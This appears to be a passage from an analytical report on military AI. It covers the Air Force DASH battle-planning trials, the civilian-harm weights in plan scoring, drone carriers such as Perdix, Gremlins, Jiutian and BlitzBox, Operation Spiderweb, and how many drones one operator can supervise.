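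Ukraine and NATO are working on narrower tools. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, reports that one of them ranks artillery plans and was in trials in October 2026. Artillery is a good place to start, because officers can compare the ranking with their own choice of guns, shells and firing positions. Someone still has to decide what counts as a better plan, since one that uses fewer shells might keep a gun in the same place long enough for the enemy to find it.

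### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some results from its trials of planning software, called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, companies and a team of military programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide which actions to take against an object. They worked through one simulated battle unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors about as often as people did. The unaided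 battle came first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

DASH 2, that July, involved matching weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference. Major General Robert Claude, who gave those figures, said that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. This error is worrying because the plan looks reasonable to anyone who does not check the forecast.

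The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes.

The best-known figures come from DASH 3 in September 2025, where American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one military team. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about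 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

The Air Force both ran the programme and judged the plans. The 97% is the best tool's result, whereas the 48% appears to cover all the human plans, so comparing the average tool with the average crew would be fairer.

*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment. He had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. They often forgot or misremembered the roughly 20 pages of unfamiliar material they had to absorb. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance for its software beforehand. Experienced planners using their own data might have done much better than 48%. Ohlund said that none of the six companies'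 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs) during DASH 3. But the simulation did not fully include weather, and people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described.

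In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in a larger wargame, MASH. About 100 people took part, and the tools included language models and agent platforms, according to Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*. In each simulation, tools from different companies passed results from one to the next, so errors can compound. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the plan, about 73% of the plans will be sound.

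Captain Adam Sochia, a MASH participant, said his team could finish five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had practised during that week, and developers seated behind the operators had changed the tools in response to their comments. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the earlier results. He did not separate the language models from the other software, so MASH offers little evidence about the quality of the language models' military advice. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later DASH that put a member of the Space Force in charge of a joint crew and collected data on workload.

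### What the score leaves to the commander

A valid plan may not be the one the commander wants. To choose among valid plans, the software needs a rule for weighing one goal against another. Suppose it offers two plans for the coast. The road plan attacks launchers as they drive along the coast road, where they are easy to find but other traffic is near. The hill plan waits until they are back in the hills, where the drones will find fewer of them and more drones will be lost. Both plans stay away from villages and are unlikely to lose more than half the drones, so both respect the limits she set.

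The tool gives one point for each launcher destroyed, subtracts a tenth of a point for each drone lost, and subtracts an amount called the civilian weight for each expected civilian death.

| | Road plan | Hill plan |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed, on average | 6 | 5 |
| Drones lost, on average | 10 | 12 |
| Civilian deaths, on average | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score with a civilian weight of 0.5 | **4.0** | 3.55 |
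| Score with a civilian weight of 1 | 3.0 | **3.3** |

The road plan ranks first with a weight of 0.5, and the hill plan ranks first with a weight of 1. The ranking switches at 0.8, although the enemy, the drones and the traffic stay the same. A weight of 0.5 means that destroying one more launcher is worth two civilian deaths, and a weight of 1 means that it is worth one. Many officers would hesitate to write either trade-off in an order, but a programmer can set it as a default without consulting them.

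The commander should set that number herself because she will answer for the choice it produces. The law of war also limits what she may choose, whatever the score. She does not need an exact weight, since she could ask the staff to show where the ranking changes and then decide whether her weight is above or below 0.8. It would also help her to know how close the result is. With a weight of 1, the road plan would win again if its expected civilian deaths were 1.6 instead of 2, and few traffic estimates are that precise.

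Some tools may leave civilian harm out of the score, which is the same as giving it no weight. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

Changing the weights cannot add a plan that the tool never generated. The launchers matter to the commander because they threaten shipping. She might protect the ships by jamming the radars for the six hours a convoy takes to pass, or by sending the convoy further out to sea. A tool that generates only attacks will produce neither plan. Even if an officer typed in the jamming plan, it would score zero for launchers destroyed and come last, though it might protect the ships with the fewest deaths.

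A long list of options can hide this gap. The top ten may be one plan with ten slightly different release times. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the options for a single problem, so the ranking effectively determines which ones get read. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "on the loop" would make some final decisions after the computer had made and ranked the recommendations. That person needs to know which factors the computer has been told to count.

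### Whether more and faster options improve command

Supporters of these tools have a good case that they save time. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that American staffs still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, and that smaller staffs with AI could cut decisions from days to minutes and be less exposed to Chinese attacks on large headquarters. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says AI could shorten the 72-hour air planning cycle but would probably bring new risks. The current cycle is too slow for targets that move often. If a launcher's position has a half-life of six hours, only about one launcher in 4,000 will still be where the sensors found it after 72 hours.

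Some claims about speed mean less than they seem to. Osborn (2026) reports that new Army networks have cut sensor-to-weapon time from minutes to milliseconds. Milliseconds can only describe data moving between machines, since a person needs longer than that to read a word.

The case for more options is weaker, partly because every score contains some error, and the top plan often ranks first because its error was favourable. If all the plans are really worth 4 points and the estimates typically miss by half a point, the best-looking of three plans will score about 4.4 on average, and the best-looking of 300 about 5.4. More candidates do help when some are truly better, but the staff should expect the top plan to perform worse than its score, and by a wider margin as the list grows.

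The war with Iran has made this a public argument. American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March 2026, half of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month, an average of more than 400 a day. Citing Axios, he writes that by July Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz.

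Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems were built to produce as many valuable targets as possible, not to judge whether hitting them would win the war. The jamming plan in the coast example fails for a similar reason. The score counts launchers, but the commander wants safe shipping.

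Feldstein's criticism is fair, but it applies mostly to the leaders. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do. O'Connor also compares Cooper's problem with remarks by American leaders during the Korean and Afghan wars, long before Maven. The strategist John Arquilla treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided", in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026). If earlier air campaigns also ran out of targets without winning, AI probably sped up an old mistake. Nobody can say how the war would have gone with slower planning and fewer strikes.

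In his post *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus goes further and argues that generative AI is bad at strategy because it lacks a robust model of the world, copes poorly with new situations and tends to flatter its users. He presumes, without offering evidence, that the Americans used AI for strategy. His point about flattery still matters for planning tools, and a staff could test for it by giving a language model the same plan twice, described once as the commander's favourite and once as a rival's.

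Faster decisions can also lead forces to act on a mistake before anyone catches it. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, a summary of O'Connor's article, recounts a CNN report that intelligence produced with AI led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the error only after moving forces to make the ship submit to inspection. The summary also cites the ethicist Joseph Chapa, who sees a paradox in armed forces adopting these systems to decide faster when checking the results slows them down.

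If the commander in the coast example gets her plans in one minute instead of 19, she could spend the 18 minutes she saves asking what the score counts and why none of the plans involves moving the convoy, or she could launch 18 minutes earlier. The published DASH results report how quickly crews and software produced plans and how many were valid, but not which option a commander under pressure would choose.

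## Drone carriers and the decisions made before launch

Whichever plan the commander in the coast example chooses, her drones have to reach the coast, and most small drones cannot fly that far from a safe base. The Perdix, an American drone weighing 290 grams, can fly for just over 20 minutes at 40 to 60 knots, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. Even at 60 knots, it would cover only about 20 nautical miles. A drone carrier can take small drones most of the way, but officers then have to make some decisions before anyone has seen the target.

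### Why small drones travel on larger platforms

Apart from reach, the main argument for carriers is cost. A drone that flies the whole way by itself needs a bigger engine and more fuel, and if it carries a warhead, the force loses the engine in the explosion. A carrier can return and fly again, so the drones it releases can be cheap.

A force can also field more drones when they are cheap. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises an article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that proposes winning through large swarms. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so that twice as many drones are four times as strong. The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and keeps firing until it is destroyed. A drone that blows up on its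 target attacks only once, so the law probably overstates how much numbers add to the strength of that kind of swarm.

Carriers can also protect their crews. We Are The Mighty's *Watch DARPA recover its Gremlins UAV in midair with a C-130* quotes the usual argument that air-launched drones let crewed aircraft stay beyond the range of enemy defences. This works only if the drones can fly further than the enemy's missiles. If the missiles on the coast reached 90 kilometres, for example, a crew releasing Perdix drones would have to fly deep inside that range.

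A larger drone, the Blitz from the American company DZYNE, does better. It can fly 150 kilometres in two hours with its bigger battery, according to *BlitzBox Packs 100 Weaponized Drones Into An Unassuming Container* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026). If a carrier released it 100 kilometres from the coast, the Blitz would take 80 minutes to get there and have 40 minutes left to search. Releasing it at 50 kilometres would double the search time but bring the carrier within range of the missiles.

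### From loading to recovery

The first step is loading the drones. The Blitz can carry a camera, jamming equipment or a two-pound warhead, and soldiers can swap these shortly before use. The staff must settle the mix before departure because the drones cannot change payloads in flight. At the same time, they normally load the area each drone will fly over.

If the carrier is lost in transit, its drones are lost with it. The crew can still turn back with little loss at this stage, because every drone is on board, but the map of the enemy's defences gets older as the carrier travels.

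A carrier has to release its drones in an order that keeps them from colliding. China's Swarm-2 launch vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, according to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a Chinese state television report. At that rate, launching 48 drones takes almost two and a half minutes. If they flew at 100 kilometres an hour, the first would be nearly four kilometres ahead of the last. Operators can choose the order, for example by sending reconnaissance drones first, or jamming drones ahead of attack drones.

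The drones then disperse towards their areas. Some designs coordinate in flight by radio. Blitz drones do not communicate with one another after launch, so they are not a swarm. DZYNE's software plans their routes and timing beforehand. This leaves no link between the drones to jam, but if a missile destroys one, no other drone will take over its area.

Contact with headquarters often depends on a relay, because hills and the curve of the earth block radio signals. The radio horizon is about 40 kilometres from a headland 100 metres high and about 500 kilometres from an aircraft at 15,000 metres. A high-flying carrier is therefore a good relay, but to serve as one it has to stay in the air after releasing the drones instead of returning to base.

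The last stage is recovery or loss. Most small attack drones are built to be lost, and DZYNE's project manager, Connor Toler, says making the Blitz recoverable is useful mainly for training. The American programme Gremlins tried to catch drones in the air. DARPA (2020), the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a C-130 transport aircraft to recover four within 30 minutes by the end of that year. In the autumn tests, DARPA made nine attempts with three drones. All nine failed, some by inches, and the drones came down by parachute.

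A C-130 finally caught a Gremlins drone in mid-air on 29 October 2021, after launching two (AIN, *Gremlins UAV Demonstrates First Mid-Air Recovery*, 2021). Engineers needed about 24 hours to prepare one of the drones to fly again (ASDNews, *Captured Dynetics Completes Historic Gremlins Air Recovery Mission*, 2021). An electrical failure destroyed another that month and left DARPA with three (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test*). Even at the rate DARPA had hoped for, collecting two dozen drones would take three hours, which is longer than a Blitz can stay in the air.

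### Tests, prototypes and announcements

Carrier programmes differ greatly in how much they have shown.

| Carrier | Drones carried | Shown or reported | Still a claim or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighters with Perdix (US) | 103 on three aircraft | Release and coordinated flight, 2016 | Production in batches of up to 1,000 |
| C-130 with Gremlins (US) | 2 in the recovery test | One recovery in the air, 2021 | Four recoveries in 30 minutes |
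| Jiutian (China) | Payload of 6 tonnes | First flight, 2025 | Release of a swarm |
| Combat Air Teaming System (India) | 24 on a Jaguar fighter | Separate flight of 75 drones, 2021 | Release from a fighter |
| Ukrainian mother drone | 2 | Use in war, according to a minister, 2025 | Range of 300 kilometres |
| Swarm-2 vehicle (China) | 48 | State television footage of a strike, 2026 | One operator for 96 drones |
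| BlitzBox container (US) | 16 | Container and drones on display, 2026 | A version for 100 drones |

In the Perdix test at China Lake, California, fighters released small drones from their flare dispensers, which normally eject decoys against missiles. The Department of Defense says there were three fighters, though later accounts often say two. The drones had to withstand a speed of Mach 0.6 and a temperature of minus 10 degrees Celsius. They then made decisions together and adjusted their formation. The test is good evidence that small drones can survive such a release and coordinate afterwards, but it did not involve an attack on a defended coast.

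Jiutian, a large jet meant to carry smaller drones, is itself a drone, so no crew would be lost with it. AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, says it can fly for 12 hours and has a ferry range of 7,000 kilometres. Its first flight, on 11 December 2025, was short and tested the overall design and basic performance, according to China Daily's *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (2025). Kadidal, in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight*, describes footage of it flying over an airbase with its landing gear down.

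TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) reproduces a state television rendering of the Jiutian releasing a swarm. At an air show in 2024, the aircraft's payload section was labelled in English "Isomerism Hive Module", apparently a mistranslation, and AVIC later confirmed that the label referred to launching swarms. Chinese aviation officials inspected the flight-test centre in April 2026, according to Army Recognition's *China Advances Jiutian Drone Mothership for Battlefield Logistics and Swarm Deployment*, so the aircraft was probably still some way from service.

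In India's Combat Air Teaming System, a crewed fighter would release a pod that glides for about 100 kilometres before releasing its drones. Hindustan Aeronautics, the manufacturer, once planned to finish development by 2024 or 2025 and now expects to introduce the system in 2027–28. The flight of 75 drones tested how they coordinate, but not whether a fighter can release them.

Ukraine has gone further in practice, with a much smaller aircraft. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, announced the first combat use of a mother drone carrying two small attack drones. He gave a range of 300 kilometres, but said the mother drone could return for another mission only if it stayed within about 100 kilometres. Fedorov was also promoting Ukraine's drone industry and published no count of successful attacks.

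Iran may have tried something similar. SlashGear's *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* cites reports that the pilot of the F-15E lost over Iran saw large drones in formation with smaller ones hanging beneath them. Intelligence officials disagree about what he saw, and he had a concussion from ejecting, so his account is weak evidence that Iran has such a system.

Ships can carry heavier drones and give them somewhere to land. Turkey landed an armed Bayraktar TB3 on the assault ship *Anadolu* in November 2024. Iran converted a container ship into the drone carrier *Shahid Bagheri*, with a runway along its deck, and put it into service in February 2025. China's *Sichuan*, an assault ship with a catapult for launching aircraft, began sea trials in November 2025. These ships mostly suit drones that return, so they are more like small aircraft carriers than like a fighter that drops Perdix drones.

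On land, the most ambitious claims concern Atlas, a Chinese system made up of the Swarm-2 vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In footage that CCTV+ released in March 2026, Atlas picks out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range, and a drone hits it. All the claims about Atlas come from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and nobody has independently verified them, as SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out. The footage also includes an animation of the swarm, and the strike, even if it happened as shown, was a single attack on a prepared range.

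The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds the claims somewhat more credible because China's civilian drone industry has announced similar advances. But those announcements are also claims, and they do not show that Atlas would work against an enemy that jams the system's radios and moves its own vehicles.

BlitzBox is a shipping container that holds Blitz drones on launch rails. DZYNE has shown a 10-foot version and is working on a 40-foot one. As of May 2026, Altman and Trevithick did not know whether any American service had bought it, but there is demand for such systems. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for containers that could lie dormant, launch drones on command and ideally need a crew of no more than two, according to TWZ's *Hunt For Container Launchers Packed With Drones Kicked-Off By Pentagon*.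 DARPA (2026) issued a request for information in April, which Altman and Trevithick say included an idea for networked swarms of up to 500 drones.

### Which decisions come earlier

The commander's main decisions about a carrier mission are what to load, when to release the drones, when to commit them to an attack, and whether she can still recall them. A commander sending a crewed aircraft faces the same decisions but can leave more of them until late in the flight.

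Loading changes least, since officers also choose a fighter's bombs before take-off. But a pilot can change her route when she sees something unexpected, while a Blitz normally flies the area someone programmed into it. With containers, that area could be chosen much earlier. If a container sits in a port for three weeks, its drones will launch with three-week-old instructions unless somebody updates them.

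A carrier releases its drones longer before they strike than an aircraft releases a bomb. A bomb usually lands within a minute or so, while a Blitz released 100 kilometres out flies for 80 minutes before it reaches the coast. If launchers stay in place with the invented half-life of six hours, about 14% of those present at release will have moved by then. The drone's basic guidance uses preset coordinates, so it cannot follow them.

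The point at which a human decides to attack can change the most. A pilot over the target can see that the vehicle is a timber lorry and decide not to bomb it. A drone operator with a working link can do the same, and DZYNE offers a mode that keeps an operator in the loop. Without a link, a drone flying to preset coordinates will attack the place an officer chose before release. If the drone searches for its own target, the last human decision is to set the limits within which it may attack.

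A drone can be recalled only if it has a link, enough battery and somewhere to land, whereas a fighter crew can decide to turn back even with a broken radio. Suppose the carrier waited at the release point, 100 kilometres from the coast, and could recover the Blitz. The drone would have to turn back after an hour, while still 25 kilometres short of the coast. Beyond that point, the commander could still stop the attack but could not save the drone. Because the drone would be lost either way, there could be pressure in the last few minutes to attack a doubtful target, but losing a cheap drone is a bad reason to risk hitting a timber lorry.

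If the enemy shoots down the carrier before release, the drones go down with it. If the carrier is also the relay and the enemy destroys it after release, the drones may fly on, but the commander can no longer redirect or stop them. Drones that need an operator's approval will not attack, but those with preset targets will carry on, even if she learns that there are civilians at the target or that a ceasefire has begun. She also loses their pictures, so her staff will need another sensor to find out what the drones hit.

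A second relay, such as a satellite, would reduce this risk. DZYNE has already operated BlitzBox by satellite, according to Toler. The other approach is to make the drones depend less on any link. Engineers on the Chinese system claim that its drones can finish the mission together even with "zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It is unclear whether "zero signal" means losing contact only with the operator or also with one another. CCTV+ describes drones that share information in flight, which they could hardly do with no signal at all.

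### One carrier or 48 separate journeys

Suppose the commander has 48 drones, and each has an 80% chance of surviving the transit to its work area. On average, 38.4 drones (80% of 48) arrive, whether they travel independently or share one carrier with the same 80% chance of surviving. With the carrier, however, either all 48 arrive or none do.

On average, the same number of drones arrive whether they travel independently or on one carrier, but the risks differ. If they travel independently, there is about a 95% chance that between 33 and 43 arrive, and the chance that none arrive is practically zero. With one carrier, the chance that none arrive is 20%. The better choice therefore depends on how many drones the mission needs. The table gives the chance that enough arrive under each option, including a third option of two carriers with 24 drones each.

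| Drones needed | One carrier | Two carriers | 48 independent drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | 80% | 96% | almost 100% |
| At least 30 | 80% | 64% | over 99% |
| At least 40 | 80% | 64% | 36% |
| At least 45 | 80% | 64% | under 1% |

Sending the drones independently is clearly safer if 30 are enough to search the hills, but if the plan needs 45, only a single carrier has a good chance of working. Two carriers guard well against losing every drone, but they are worse than one when the mission needs more than 24, because both have to get through.

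The square law, under which strength rises with the square of the number of drones, would favour the single carrier. A carrier with a four-in-five chance of arriving delivers 80% of full strength on average, while a force that loses a fifth of its drones keeps only about 64%, since 0.8 squared is 0.64. A planning tool that scored plans by this average would rank the single carrier first, and the score would not show the one-in-five chance of total failure.

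Software can calculate all these figures, but the commander has to decide how bad total failure would be. If a convoy sails tomorrow and nothing else can protect it, she may prefer a smaller force that is almost certain to arrive. If she has another carrier and a week to try again, the gamble is easier to justify. She had already decided she could accept losing half her drones. With one carrier, the chance of exceeding that limit during transit alone is 20%, compared with 4% for two. Another commander could reasonably set a different limit and choose the single carrier.

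The equal 80% chances simplify the comparison but are unlikely in practice. Small drones may not have the range to make the journey, and a storm could bring down many of them together, so their losses would not be independent. A carrier is easier to detect, but it might stay far enough away to have a 95% chance of surviving. In that case 45.6 drones would arrive on average, and the chance of losing them all would fall to 5%. Counting only drones also leaves out the risk that the enemy destroys a valuable aircraft and kills its crew.

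### Operation Spiderweb and the problem of warning

A launcher that looks civilian can avoid much of the danger of transit, because the enemy does not know it is there. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with drones from launchers hidden on civilian lorries. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones, each with its own operator, after more than 18 months of preparation. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. Even the lower figure is a large loss for Russia, which cannot easily replace its older bombers. If Zelensky's account of the operators is right, people could still make decisions late in the attack, although the launchers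 had travelled across Russia long before. A carrier can leave some decisions until that stage if the links work and there are enough operators.

The attack gave Russia very little warning. A drone flying from Ukraine at 200 kilometres an hour would have needed about 20 hours to reach Belaya, and somebody might have noticed it on the way. One released near the base needs only minutes. In that time, officers have to judge who is attacking, whether more launchers are waiting and whether a larger attack will follow. Some of the targeted aircraft were nuclear-capable bombers, so misjudging whether a larger attack would follow could have been disastrous.

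Russia did not respond as though a nuclear war had begun, so Spiderweb is poor evidence that such attacks cause uncontrolled escalation. But Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than three years and could easily guess who was responsible. In a crisis between countries not yet at war, a government might blame the wrong country or mistake a limited attack for the start of an invasion. Like Ukraine in Spiderweb, Israel attacked from inside enemy territory at the start of its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025.

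Hidden launchers also put real civilian vehicles under suspicion. If one lorry in 10,000 near an airbase carries a launcher, a check with the same error rates as the detector in the coastal map example will flag about 100 innocent drivers. A search would delay those drivers by an hour or so, but guards who expect drones to emerge within seconds may shoot before searching.

Supporters can reply that Ukraine had few other ways of reaching the military aircraft it struck, which had been bombing its cities. That is a strong argument for the attack, though it does not make lorry drivers any safer. An army can avoid this problem by carrying the containers openly on military vehicles. But Altman and Trevithick count a launcher's resemblance to an ordinary shipping container as an advantage, because it makes the launcher harder to target. An enemy who cannot tell launchers from ordinary containers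 may attack both.

The commander in the coast example could avoid the missiles by hiding her drones on a merchant ship. But her purpose is to protect shipping, and if the enemy found out, its launcher crews would have a reason to fire on every passing merchant ship.

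## How one person directs wingmen and swarms

Somebody has to direct the two dozen drones in the coast example once they reach the hills. Ukraine gave every drone in Operation Spiderweb its own operator, which works but takes a lot of people. Even a very small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Armed forces would like one person to direct many drones. How many one person can direct depends mainly on how long each drone can operate without help, and on what happens when several need help at once.

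### Piloting, tasking and supervising

A person who *pilots* a drone steers it continuously, usually by watching its camera, and the drone achieves little when they look away.

A person who *tasks* drones gives each one a job, such as searching a valley, and leaves the flying to software. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, compare this with strategy video games such as StarCraft II, where a player selects units, gives them a command and watches them carry it out. In their 2014 phone app, the user likewise tapped one or more drones on a map and then a destination. They think the idea has held up well, since the battlefield consoles that Ukrainians and Israelis reportedly use follow a similar sequence.

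A person who *supervises* a group gives it a single goal, and software divides the work. The operator in the coast example might outline the hills on a map and order a search without choosing which drone goes where. The operator then steps in only when something goes wrong or a decision needs a human.

An operator might use all three in one mission, supervising the search, tasking one drone to go back to a barn, and then steering it by hand for a closer look through the door. Supervision saves the most labour, but the operator sees the least detail. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce an operator's workload. But operators often still need to see individual drones to find out what has gone wrong with one.

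### Dividing three areas among three drones

Suppose drones A, B and C have to search a valley, a ridge and a quarry. The table gives each drone's flight time to each area in minutes.

| | Valley | Ridge | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Drone B | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Drone C | 9 | 8 | 10 |

With central allocation, one program collects every drone's position and assigns the areas. A simple rule is to take the areas in order and give each to the nearest free drone. A gets the valley, C gets the ridge and B has to fly to the quarry, for a total of 26 minutes. If the program instead compares all six possible assignments, it can send A to the ridge, B to the valley and C to the quarry, which takes only 21 minutes. The nearest-drone rule does badly because A is only a minute closer to the valley than B is, but four minutes closer to the ridge.

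In auction-style allocation, drones divide the areas by exchanging bids. In one version, each drone bids for its nearest area, and its bid is the number of minutes it would lose by going to its next-nearest area instead. Drone A bids 2 for the valley because the ridge is two minutes further away, but B bids 5 and wins. C bids 1 for the ridge. With the valley taken, A bids 6 for the ridge because the quarry is six minutes further away than the ridge. C can raise its bid only to 2, so A wins the ridge and C takes the quarry.

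This auction finds the 21-minute assignment without giving any one program the whole table. A simpler auction, in which the drones bid their flight times and the shortest time wins, produces the 26-minute assignment again.

Central allocation is easier to check, and the program can use information that the drones lack, such as a new satellite picture. But it needs a working link to every drone. An auction can continue when the drones lose contact with headquarters, as long as they still receive one another's messages. If B's bid never reaches A, both A and B fly to the valley, C goes to the ridge, and no drone goes to the quarry.

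### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct without their performance falling. A formula from the early 2000s estimates it as follows:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If an operator can leave each drone for 90 seconds and must then give it 15 seconds of attention, there is time to deal with six others while one works alone, so the fan-out is 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7.

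Operators often have to wait during an interaction, for example while a picture comes through over a slow link. If the wait adds 15 seconds, each interaction takes 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. The commander in the coast example would then need six operators instead of four for her 24 drones.

Neglect time depends on the job as well as the drone. The same drone might fly over open sea for ten minutes without help but need attention every 20 seconds among wooded hills. Hunt and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the limit on swarm size varies too much with the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour for one figure to apply universally.

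A more serious problem is that the formula assumes requests arrive one at a time. Suppose 20 drones find possible launchers and request approval to attack within the same minute. To answer them all in that minute, the operator would have three seconds for each. If each approval needs 15 seconds, clearing the queue takes five minutes, and the last drone waits four minutes and 45 seconds for its review to begin. At 100 kilometres an hour, it could fly almost eight kilometres in that time. Yet if those were the only requests in an hour, the operator would be busy for about 8% of it, so an hourly average would make the job look very easy.

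The plan itself can cause bursts like this. If a carrier releases 20 drones at three-second intervals and sends them to areas equally far away, they will all arrive within a minute of each other. Staggering their arrival or having a second operator on call for those few minutes would help.

Random timing causes queues too. If requests arrive at random and each takes 15 seconds, drones wait an average of 7.5 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, and more than a minute when the operator is busy 90% of the time. The fan-out formula assumes the operator is never idle, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

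### DARPA's swarm trials

One person directed a large swarm in a well-documented test, the final exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 at a training site at Fort Campbell. The programme developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in towns. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that one of the teams, CCAST, hoped to bring 250 vehicles but brought 183, none of which cost more than $3,900. On 16 November the team placed 91 vehicles in the launch zone and deployed 74 of them, many more than once.

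One person, the swarm commander, ran all this through a virtual-reality display. The commander loaded a plan that the team had prepared, launched it and added tasks as events unfolded. According to Oregon State University, Julie Adams, one of the researchers, compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. A common play sent five drones to look at a building, four for the sides and one for the roof. If the commander did not name particular drones, the software chose the nearest free ones with the right equipment, much like the nearest-drone rule in the example above.

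Much of the trouble came from drones blocking one another's routes. DARPA had deliberately kept the launch zone small. The drones' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team tried to keep them five metres apart. A blocked drone had to hover while its software looked for another route, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, the commander was busy moving drones out of the way, stopping tasks and issuing new ones.

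By the fifteenth minute, most of the drones were back at the launch zone. Some had finished their tasks or run low on power, and the exercise's mock defences had "neutralised" many others. The team revived those drones, changed all the batteries by hand and sent the swarm out again. The next day, gusts of 29 miles an hour disrupted the team's plans.

Brown and Adams also ran the same plan in a simulator, which predicted many blockages around one heavily defended building. None occurred in the actual exercise, because the mock defences knocked the drones out before they could get in one another's way. Low congestion on the map can therefore be a sign of heavy losses.

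*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders' workload during the exercises. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported how busy, stressed and tired they were. In the final exercise they also wore sensors, which can detect brief spikes in workload between reports. The commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time while managing more than 100 vehicles, according to IEEE Spectrum.

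Adams put it a little differently in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, saying that the estimated workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. The two descriptions can both be right, because the longest shifts lasted three and a half hours, and 3% of that is about six minutes, or perhaps two short spells of overload. That is a good result for a whole shift, but it would be less reassuring if most of the drones needed permission to attack during those six minutes.

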